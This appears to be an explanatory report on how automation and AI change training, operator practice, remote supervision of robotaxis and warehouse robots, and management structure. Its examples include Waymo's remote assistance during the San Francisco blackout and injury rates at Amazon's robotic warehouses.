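A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose an expert produces X a year and everyone discounts the future at a rate r. A trainee has no money and receives no wage, but can leave at any time and earn the value of what they have learned so far, x. The firm therefore teaches gradually, so that at each time t the trainee gains as much by staying until training ends at time T as by leaving:

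x = X·exp(−r(T − t))

The firm keeps what the trainee produces during training, which has a total discounted value of X·T·exp(−rT), where X is a fully trained worker's yearly output, T is the number of years of training and r is the yearly discount rate. This value is largest when training lasts 1/r years, and the trainee then starts with enough knowledge to produce X/e a year. If X is 100 and r is 20%, the firm teaches the trainee enough to produce about 37 a year at the start, and the rest over five years.

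An AI that can only do work worth 20 changes nothing, because the trainee already produces more than that. If the AI can do work worth 50, the firm has to train the trainee up to 50 before it gets anything back, so it has less knowledge left to exchange for the trainee's work.

| Value of work the AI can do | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 years | 100% |
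| 50 | 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 49% |
| 95 | 1.05 | 3 months | 13% |

Trainees also take up experts' time and make mistakes, so a firm would stop training people well before its gain reached zero. AI that makes experts more productive has the opposite effect. If it raised the expert's output to 200 but could still produce only 50 by itself, the ratio would be 4 and the firm would keep training people.

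Kellogg Insight (2026) reports that hiring of entry-level workers, but not experienced ones, has declined in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. This early sign of a problem fits the theory that firms hire fewer beginners when training them no longer pays, but the research doesn't show that this caused the decline.

Someone who takes over twice a year may be valuable to the depot without producing much. Garicano and Rayo measure expertise by output, so their ratio doesn't capture the value of having that person ready. The depot would have to treat training as part of the cost of the machine. It has more reason to do so for knowledge of its own cell than for general skills, because competitors can't use that knowledge.

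### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. If the parcel operator can sort 300 parcels an hour and the arm sorts 900, the depot sorts 300 fewer parcels for each half hour of manual work, or about 4% of an eight-hour shift's output. The depot can schedule this work when few lorries are waiting. But operators won't learn to diagnose a failing gripper by sorting parcels with clean labels, so some sessions should involve finding a fault.

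Airlines face the same trade-off when pilots practise on passenger flights. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), non-binding advice from Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, encourages manual flying when weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience allow. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off at lower altitudes. EASA's advice is more cautious about practice on normal flights than *Flightpath Management* (2022), the guidance from the US regulator, the FAA.

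Permission to practise may not be enough if workers fear that their mistakes will count against them. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which respondents said pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared monitoring software would flag their deviations. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise less. A depot should therefore keep mistakes made during scheduled practice out of operators' performance ratings.

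Simulators let people practise handling faults that are too dangerous or rare to rehearse on the real machine. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, more expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so trainers should also teach general ways of investigating problems. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Varying the faults and sometimes giving no warning would be a better test.

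Rotating workers between jobs gives them practice as part of their normal work. *Flying the Needles* recommends moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights more often, although the study didn't test whether this helps. A depot could rotate its operators through a manual line for awkwardly shaped parcels and start trainees there. This costs little if the depot needs the line anyway, but a depot that keeps the line only for training has to pay for the space, the staff and the slower sorting.

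Even with these remedies, an operator won't know what the machine was doing just before it failed. For that, the failure has to be visible and slow enough for a person to catch up. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a suction cup leaks, for instance, the controller may run the pump harder and harder until the arm drops a box. An alarm when the pump first runs harder than normal might give the operator an hour's notice instead of none. In return, the depot has to install extra sensors and accept some false alarms and occasional unnecessary stops.

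### When a safe stop is better

Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as flight, can't simply stop, so a person or an automatic system has to keep them stable. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, a person has no time to understand it, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge thought engineers shouldn't build a process at all if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. When there is a little more time, operators can use thoroughly rehearsed responses to gain a few minutes for diagnosis.

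Taking over can also make things worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator wrongly showed that a valve had closed. The operators reasonably concluded that the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, which let the reactor core overheat. Ron McLeod, a retired human-factors specialist, told Knowable Magazine that the plant would have shut down safely if the operators had done nothing.

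A safe stop makes more sense as failures become rarer, because keeping people in practice still costs about the same. Suppose practice costs €3,000 a year for each parcel cell, and each stop costs €200 in late deliveries that a successful takeover would avoid. With 50 failures a year, practice costs €60 per failure, which is less than the €200 it saves. With five failures, it costs €600 per failure, and the depot should let the cell stop. The break-even point is 15 failures a year if every takeover succeeds, and higher if some takeovers fail.

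A cell that can stop safely needs someone who can find out why it stopped before anyone restarts it. Its operator doesn't need to work quickly by hand or know the state of the belt at every moment. The depot can therefore cut back on manual practice, but it still has to train people in diagnosis, which the 747 pilots found much harder than flying by hand.

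## How many machines can one person supervise?

A company that supports hundreds of parcel cells will want a few remote specialists to serve them all. The *supervision ratio* is the number of machines each person on duty is responsible for. Driverless taxis show how high this ratio can go and what happens when too many machines need help at once. Waymo, which runs one of the largest robotaxi fleets in the US, had about 70 people on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per person.

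### What sets the ratio

The work a fleet creates depends on how often its machines send requests for help and how long each request takes. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to answer it. That would create 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 people busy. The request rate and response time are invented, since Waymo publishes neither.

Better machines need help less often, but the requests that remain may be the hard ones. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 requests take 20 seconds each and the other 300 take two minutes each, which still averages 30 seconds. If the software learns to handle all the easy ones, the number of requests falls by 90%, but the number of people needed falls by only 60%, from 25 to ten.

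The company also needs spare people, and the number depends on how long a machine can safely wait for help. A ten-minute wait matters little for a robot arm that can put a doubtful parcel on a holding shelf and carry on, but a car that has stopped in a junction blocks traffic immediately.

Sharing staff across the fleet reduces waiting. If each of 70 people looked after their own 43 vehicles, a request would wait about 17 seconds on average, because a second vehicle would sometimes need help while the person was busy with the first. If all 70 answered requests from the whole fleet, hardly any request would wait. This comparison assumes that requests arrive independently, but when one event affects many machines at once, everyone in the shared pool is busy.

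### Advice that the vehicle can reject

Waymo's staff provide *remote assistance*, which means they help vehicles from a distance on request and don't watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an agent responds to a specific request and then returns to the pool of available agents. The driving software decides whether to use the advice. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In most cases the software resolves the issue before the agent answers.

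The machine has formal authority over the driving. The agent can still have real authority, because the software requests help in uncertain situations and may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist its sensors have detected. But federal investigators found that one Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites this case as a reason to doubt the industry's assurances that vehicles will ignore dangerous advice.

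US Senator Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they used remote staff. His office published their replies together, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The table combines these replies with figures that some companies later gave his office.

| Company | Most that remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds |
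|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
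| Waymo | Give advice; specialists can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | 333 at worst |

Waymo said it had never used the 2 mph function outside training.

Markey's office treats the delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in that time. The delay matters much less when someone is only suggesting a way round a parked lorry while the car stands still. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay is dangerous when the remote worker only gives advice.

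Waiting for a free agent can take far longer than sending the signal, and the companies disclosed much less about the wait. All seven refused to say how often their staff intervene. Motional came closest to an answer, writing in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That is good evidence that the software got better at avoiding obstacles, but without totals it doesn't show how much work remains.

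Waymo also treats its exact ratio as confidential. The figure of one agent to 43 vehicles is the whole fleet divided by the staff on duty, although some vehicles will be parked and agents are not assigned to particular vehicles. The fleet has grown since. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, there would be one for every 56 vehicles, but it may have added staff too.

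### How a queue gets out of hand

At the invented rate of 30 seconds a request, 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 vehicles.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per hour | Agents needed to keep up | Result with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | Almost no waiting |
| 2.7 | 8,100 | 67.5 | Average wait of about 8 seconds |
| 6 | 18,000 | 150 | Backlog grows by 9,600 an hour |

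Waiting times give little warning of trouble in a pool this large. A manager who saw an average wait of eight seconds might think the service had plenty of spare capacity when it was within 4% of its limit.

If the vehicles kept driving and each sent six requests an hour, 9,600 requests would be waiting after the first hour. A new request would then wait 69 minutes. Even if the rate immediately fell back to one request per vehicle per hour, the agents would need another hour and 47 minutes to clear the backlog.

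If each vehicle instead stops until it gets an answer, it can't send more requests, so the backlog levels off. Within about half an hour, each vehicle would be alternating between 10 minutes of driving and 11 minutes of waiting. About 1,600 of the 3,000 would be stationary at any moment, even with every agent working nonstop.

The company could solve this by finding another 80 agents or by taking vehicles off the road, since 70 agents could keep up with fewer than 1,400 vehicles driving. Zoox has a similar policy. According to its letter, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre.

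### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a human agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some vehicles then waited in streets already congested. Waymo suspended its service shortly before 6 p.m. and resumed it in most of the area the next day.

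SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and the same vehicle could stop more than once. After more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, including an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters on their way to the substation fire.

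San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had to wait when they tried to get the streets cleared. They called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. When a car has no driver, a police officer has no one at the scene to ask to move it.

A shortage of staff may not fully explain the delays. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, 70 agents would have needed 50 minutes to answer them all, which would have been manageable over an afternoon and evening. But the requests may have arrived in a short burst or taken much longer to answer, or Waymo may have had fewer people available.

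Poor handling of the queue is another possibility. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that weak systems for ranking and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith was speculating about the cause, but also pointed to images of robotaxis blocking one another. In such a line, freeing a car at the back doesn't help until someone frees the one in front.

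Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the rule that generated the requests was part of the software. Waymo had added the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A check that takes one agent half a minute in a small fleet can overwhelm the whole staff when a large fleet sends many requests at once.

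Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans, and later told city officials that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritising problems. The software change reduces agents' workload by letting the vehicles decide more cases alone. This makes sense if agents nearly always confirmed what the software proposed, but Waymo hasn't published how often they did. It also declined to tell the city how long vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

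### A fixed ratio or a duty to keep up?

California's legislators first tried to set a maximum ratio of vehicles to remote workers. An early version of Senate Bill 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, and the California State Assembly was considering one for every five in June 2026. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 workers under the first rule and 600 under the second. If each vehicle sent one 30-second request per hour, 600 workers would be busy only 4% of the time. But if all 3,000 vehicles sent requests at once, 600 workers could handle them all within two and a half minutes, while 70 workers would need 21 minutes.

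Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called such requirements arbitrary and objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote advisers alike. That objection is sound on staffing, because one person can steer only one car at a time but can advise dozens if the cars rarely request help. A number that suits this year's software could also be badly wrong for next year's.

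The legislature dropped the ratio. The law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), instead requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicles off. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they identify in their planning. The rules take effect in July 2028. They address the real problem better than a ratio does, but the capacity rule depends on a company foreseeing the right emergency. A company that never considered a citywide blackout would plan for too few sessions.

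California also now requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A company can meet that limit during a surge only if it reserves some staff for these calls.

### Remote help for picking robots

The same arithmetic applies when remote staff help warehouse robots that pick or sort goods. Suppose a supplier supports 200 parcel-sorting arms from one office. Each arm handles 900 parcels an hour and asks for help with 2% of them. At ten seconds per answer, the 3,600 requests an hour keep ten people busy, so the supplier puts 15 on duty to leave a comfortable margin.

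One morning a large retailer switches to glossy bags that are harder for the cameras to read. At half the arms, requests rise from 2% to 10% of parcels. The supplier now gets 10,800 requests an hour, enough work for 30 people, and its staff can answer only half of them. If the problem lasts a day, the average workload for the month rises only from ten people to fewer than 11, so a supplier that planned from monthly averages wouldn't anticipate the surge.

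Besides glossy bags, a faulty software update could make every arm fail at once, and so could the loss of the supplier's office or its network connection. Waymo's letter describes four centres in separate places, with work moving automatically to another centre if one fails. A supplier with a single office needs arms that can wait safely without human help.

Waiting safely is easier in a depot than on a road, but only until the holding shelf is full. In the glossy-bag example, an affected arm sets aside 90 parcels an hour and gets answers for about 45. A shelf with room for 60 fills up in 80 minutes, and then the arm has to stop. But an on-site operator who can sort 300 parcels an hour by hand could clear the 45 left over each hour in nine minutes. The depot can therefore run with fewer remote staff if it keeps somebody nearby who still knows how to sort by hand.

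The supplier also needs to decide in advance whose request comes first. Anything that could hurt someone should come first, then arms that are holding up other machines, then medical parcels and parcels whose lorry is about to leave. If requests were handled in order of arrival, an arm holding a heavy crate would have to wait behind dozens of requests about torn labels. Requests that the arm has since resolved should drop out of the queue.

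When thousands of requests have the same cause, a specialist could change the camera settings or tell the arms to send all glossy bags to a manual line, instead of approving each bag. Waymo did something similar when it gave its vehicles information about the outage. A mistake in such a change would affect thousands of parcels, so the supplier should try it on a few arms first.

### The job of answering machines

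In the robotaxi example with one request per vehicle per hour, an agent answers 43 requests, spends 21 minutes of the hour on them and waits for the rest. During a surge, the same agent has no pause. The idle time is the reserve that keeps a surge from turning into a backlog, though managers may see it as waste and cut staff. They could instead fill it with work that agents can drop at once, such as practising on recorded cases. According to May Mobility's letter, the company already turns badly handled requests into training simulations.

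Each request alerts the agent, so the agent doesn't have to watch a screen for a rare fault. The hard part is understanding an unfamiliar scene within seconds and then moving on to another. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. Time matters because the same agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, but only 5,600 at 45 seconds. But an agent in a hurry is more likely to miss a school bus's stop sign. After a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends the agent's certification until the agent has retrained. It could ease the conflict between speed and correctness by judging speed only on simple requests.

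The companies differ widely in how long they have people do this work. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, with three or four days off after each run of shifts. May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Tesla's shifts typically include seven and a half hours of active work. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time, and the system passes their requests to someone else. None of the letters gives error rates by hour of shift, which would help show whether 12 hours is too long.

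Because advice is easy to give from a distance, the jobs can move abroad. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where outside contractors help to oversee them. A team based entirely in the US handles collisions and contact with the police. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Markey's office objects that these agents need only a Philippine driving licence, though Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules. California's new law requires remote drivers to be in the US, but it appears to let advisers like Waymo's work elsewhere.

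Some of the work has to stay local. In San Francisco, 63 vehicles had to be retrieved by hand, which staff in Manila or Michigan could not have done. The California law will require companies to send a technician immediately after a crash or when emergency services ask for one. A warehouse supplier that moves its remote staff abroad will still need someone near each depot who can free a jammed gripper.

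## How do jobs and management change when robots do the routine work?

When robots sort parcels and remote staff handle the robots' queries, the people left in a depot do different work and may need less managing. Some of the best evidence comes from Canada, where firms that bought robots employed more people but fewer managers.

### Fewer managers in Canadian firms

Canada makes very few industrial robots, so firms usually import them. In *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, Dixon (2020) used customs records from 1996 to 2017 to identify which firms bought robots and how much they spent. Dixon linked these records to tax data on 168,729 firms and to a government survey of about 4,000 workplaces, and later published the research with Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu.

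Firms that buy robots differ from firms that don't, so Dixon compared each firm with itself before and after the purchase, and also matched buyers with similar firms in the same industry, province and year that had no robots. Employment at the buyers rose by about 10% in the year they adopted robots and was about 14% higher five years later. The table converts Dixon's other estimates into the change associated with doubling a firm's stock of robots.

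| Outcome | Change when the robot stock doubles |
|---|---|
| Managers | About 5% fewer |
| Middle-skilled workers | 2–6% fewer |
| Low-skilled workers | 1–4% more |
| High-skilled workers | About 1% more |
| People under each manager | About a quarter of a person more |
| Non-managers decide on training | 5 percentage points more likely |
| Owners or headquarters choose the technology | 5–6 percentage points more likely |

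Both kinds of decision moved away from managers, but in opposite directions. This suggests that firms were doing more than cutting surplus managers, since the remaining managers might otherwise have gained responsibilities.

The survey data cover only 2001 to 2006, and the figures on who makes decisions come from two rounds, in 2003 and 2005. Robots at that time mostly welded cars, tended plastics machines and handled metal parts, and were poorly suited to varied work. Newer evidence concerns AI in general. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms that cut layers of management after adopting AI, and 2023 research by Babina and colleagues finding that firms that invested in AI became flatter. These findings agree with Dixon's, but most of the AI in those firms probably did office work.

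### Why one manager can oversee more people

Dixon argues that robots make output more consistent, which leaves managers with less to monitor. A supervisor of ten people who sort by hand has to check that they turn up, keep pace and don't misread labels when tired, whereas a robot arm doesn't get tired or slow down to keep its quota low. Firms with more robots were also more likely to report that a reorganisation had made performance easier to measure.

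The mix of workers may also affect how many people each manager oversees. A manager can supervise many people whose work is standardised, and skilled technicians often know more about a fault than their manager does. But technicians may want more advice, so Dixon's theory doesn't predict whether their managers will oversee more people or fewer.

Cost-cutting seems a less likely explanation. Firms that bought robots began to give more weight to the quality of their products and services, but not to labour costs. Their employees also had less notice of their working hours, which Dixon takes as a sign that robots had left people with the less predictable work.

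A manager can oversee only a limited number of people if some decisions always need a person. In the model in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, AI reduces the routine part of managing each worker but can't remove the rest. If every worker takes up at least 2% of a manager's time, for example, no manager can oversee more than 50, however good the software is.

### Workers, solvers and machines

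In what economists call a *knowledge hierarchy*, people with less knowledge do the routine work and pass exceptions to people with more. Luis Garicano introduced the model in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to it.

In their version, each job involves a problem of unknown difficulty. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of these problems and takes the rest to a "solver". Each question uses up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a job, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

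n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

workers. If depot operators solve 80% of problems themselves and each question takes a tenth of a job's time, one solver can support 50 operators. If better tools let operators solve 90%, the number doubles to 100.

That calculation assumes operators handle as many problems as before. If software speeds them up, they may ask more questions an hour even though they need help with a smaller share of problems. This may be why the best number of workers per manager can fall at first as automation improves, and rise only later, in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025).

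In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI can also take a place in the hierarchy. A basic system has about as much knowledge as a human worker, so it takes over routine work and moves some people up to solving problems. An advanced system has as much knowledge as a human solver, so it answers questions and moves some solvers back to routine work. These effects also depend on whether the AI can do jobs by itself or only give advice.

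Their formulas give the wages below when knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each question takes half of a job's time. A wage of 1 equals the value of one completed job.

| AI available | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, works and advises | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, works and advises | 0.43 | 2.00 |
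| Basic, advises only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, advises only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

AI that only gives advice helps people at the bottom the most, because it doesn't compete with them for work. But the economy produces more when AI can also do the work, so a government that restricts AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

Experts can earn more while supporting smaller teams. In the same example, the best solver supports about 8.5 people without AI, but about 3.5 AI workers once basic AI is available. The AI workers can solve fewer problems on their own than the former team, so they need help more often. The solver still earns more because the AI workers are cheap.

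Ide and Talamàs built the model for office work and explicitly distinguish AI from robots. A firm can move software to any computer it rents, but a robot arm has to suit a particular site, so old and new robots will work side by side. The model also ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale, but in a depot the software may store every postcode while the operator can recognise solvent by its smell. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows for such differences, and in its model people and AI can sometimes solve problems together that neither could solve alone.

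### Why headquarters takes decisions back

Automation can also change who makes decisions unrelated to operating machines. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) models a firm with an established division and a new one that faces uncertain conditions.

Suppose a parcel company starts delivering groceries and has to decide how much dock space and money to shift to the new service. The grocery manager knows how demand is changing, but headquarters doesn't. The manager also favours groceries and values each euro of parcel profit at only α euros. Headquarters can decide without the manager's information or leave the decision to the manager despite this bias.

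Dogan and colleagues assume that how well a decision suits a division affects the output of its people but not of its machines. Once machines do much of the grocery work, a bad decision therefore does less harm, and headquarters loses less by not knowing what the manager knows. On a scale where a division without machines gains 100 more in a good year than in a bad one, the manager's information is worth 4.2 to headquarters with no automation. It is worth only 1.4 if machines do half of the grocery tasks.

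If headquarters makes the decision, it does best to put all its machines in the grocery service, where it is short of information. If the manager decides, it should put them in the parcel service, to protect that service from the manager's bias. Headquarters should take the decision itself when

ζ ≥ 3 − 1/α,

where ζ is the amount of automation the firm has, as a share of one division's tasks. If α is 0.4, the switch comes at 50%. The table shows the expected loss compared with a good year in both divisions.

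| Automation available | Loss if the manager decides | Loss if headquarters decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The manager loses authority even though no machine has taken over any of the manager's own work. But at 80% automation, headquarters gains only 0.1 by taking over, so almost any other reason to trust the manager would outweigh that gain. Automation can change who should decide only when α is between a third and a half. Below that range headquarters always should, and above it the manager always should.

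Headquarters could ask the manager for a report before deciding. Dogan and colleagues find that this strengthens the case for deciding centrally, but that the reports become vaguer as automation increases, because the manager and headquarters disagree more about what to do.

The model fits Dixon's finding that owners took over the choice of technology. It doesn't explain why training decisions moved to non-managers. Perhaps the people who work beside a robot know best what they need to learn, and have little reason to mislead the firm about it.

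### Pay when effort is hard to see

Robots and AI can make work easier without making careful work cheaper for the firm. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) studies a worker whose effort the firm can't observe. The firm can pay for good results but can't fine the worker for bad ones.

Suppose a depot worker decides what to do with damaged parcels. The right decision is worth 100 to the depot. Careful work always leads to it, while quick work leads to it 60% of the time. The worker would need 30 to make up for the effort of careful work and 14 for that of quick work. In another job, the worker could get 5 after subtracting the effort.

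If the depot pays w for each right decision, the worker gets w − 30 from careful work and 0.6w − 14 from quick work. The depot therefore has to pay at least 40 to get careful work. Suppose an AI tool drafts a plausible decision at once, but checking it properly still takes time. The tool cuts the cost of quick work from 14 to 4 and the cost of careful work only from 30 to 28, so the depot now has to pay at least 60 to get careful work.

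| | Pay for careful work | Depot's profit from careful work | Pay for quick work | Depot's profit from quick work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| With AI | 60 | 40 | 9 | 51 |

The depot responds by accepting quick work at low pay. Its profit falls from 60 to 51, and the worker's gain after effort falls from 10 to 5. Both would be better off without the tool, but a worker who can adopt it alone will do so, because it makes any given job easier. If the worker could get at least 16 elsewhere, the depot would again do best to pay for careful work. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that policies that improve workers' alternatives can raise efficiency as well as pay.

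They call the careful job a good job and the quick one a bad job. Both may involve the same parcels, but the good job includes judgement, checking and responsibility for the result, while the bad job involves following a narrow routine to an acceptable standard. A depot could create bad jobs by having operators follow on-screen instructions to clear jams and leaving all diagnosis to a remote specialist.

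The result depends on the tool making quick work easier to a greater extent than careful work. Fahn and colleagues cite evidence of this for AI writing and customer-support tools, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes might help careful and hasty workers equally. The result would also change if the depot could measure effort directly, because it could then pay 33 for careful work with the AI tool and make a profit of 67. Sensors can easily count the items a worker picks, but they can't easily measure how well the worker investigates a fault, so firms may find it hardest to reward careful work on the tasks that robots leave to people.

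Robots can also weaken the pressure that colleagues put on each other. Suppose two packers share a target, which they meet 90% of the time if both work hard, 70% if one does and 50% if neither does. Each will work hard only if it raises their expected bonus by at least 2. If a packer thinks only of today, working hard adds 20 points to the chance of meeting the target, so the depot has to offer each a bonus of 10 for meeting it. But if the packers work together every day and each would slack off in response to the other, one packer's slacking would eventually lower the chance from 90% to 50%, so a bonus of just over 5 each is enough.

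If a robot replaces one packer and always does its share, the other packer no longer has a colleague who might respond. That packer now needs a bonus of 10, so the depot pays one person about as much in bonuses as it used to pay two. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Cheng and co-authors in which replacing some members of a team with AI also changes the incentives of the rest. The depot could instead have two people share responsibility for several robots, if they can see each other's work.

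### From picker to "quarterback"

At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, robots bring shelves to workers, sort parcels and move loaded carts. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider visit, reports that the warehouse employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023. Amazon attributes the growth mainly to customer demand. A senior manager, Mohammed Khan, estimated that one Robin robot arm can do sorting that used to take two to seven people, so the same volume of parcels would need fewer sorters.

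Briana Brager joined Amazon as a picker, collecting items for orders. Brager now watches the machines and, when equipment stops or packages get stuck, sends people where they are needed. Colleagues call the job the "quarterback", and Brager prepared for it with two weeks of intensive training and a period of shadowing. Brager told Business Insider, "We call the shots," and finds the work less physically demanding than picking.

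People also deal with damaged products, wrong labels and items in the wrong place, according to Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, a Swedish account of the visit. The knowledge-hierarchy model predicts this division of work, with machines doing the routine work and people handling the exceptions. Amazon reports that its advanced sites have about 30% more maintenance, reliability and engineering roles. These roles may make up a small share of the workforce, so the figure doesn't show how many pickers can expect to get one.

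### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Most warehouse workers don't become coordinators, and robots can make their jobs both safer and harder. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The study drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

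Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but no time off. Counting only lost working days would therefore show the drop in severe injuries but not the rise in non-severe ones. Based on the study's percentages, total injuries rise with robots if a traditional site has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

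Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to faster work. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them long walks, but those walks rested their arms and backs between picks. The increase in injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported picking targets two to three times those at traditional sites. The posts are unverified, but Carrier Management (2020) reported that the news organisation Reveal had found a similar gap. Workers had to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones.

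Reveal also found that the rate of serious injuries was 50% higher at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. Reveal's category was broader than the severe injuries that fell by 40%, because it included injuries that restricted someone's duties as well as those that led to time off.

Amazon disputes that robots make its warehouses more dangerous. In 2022, its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer incidents that led to time off than its other sites, according to company figures in Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023). The lower rate of incidents that led to time off is consistent with the direction of the study's findings, but the lower injury total is harder to reconcile with a large rise in strains. Amazon may have improved its robotic sites after 2019, or the two groups of warehouses may have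 differed in ways other than their use of robots.

iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas* reports that Amazon has also objected that its critics rely on old data. The company says that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable incidents fell by 43% and its rate of lost-time incidents by 70%. The objection to old data is fair, since Amazon has introduced several new kinds of robot since 2019. But the worldwide figures don't separate robotic from traditional sites, so they can't show whether the pattern in the study has disappeared.

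### A supervisor who can't slow the machine

Greenwood, who co-wrote the study, warned that robots working near people can "dictate the pace of work". A robot behind a fence can also do this by delivering the next shelf as soon as the worker finishes with the last one.

Newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, but this doesn't necessarily put workers in charge. Amazon is testing a version of its Proteus cart-moving robot that workers can direct by telling it what they need. The robot then works out "the priority, the route, the timing", Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics division, says in FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. The software therefore decides when the cart arrives and when somebody has to unload it. Amazon's disputed staffing software could similarly narrow a coordinator's job by deciding who works where.

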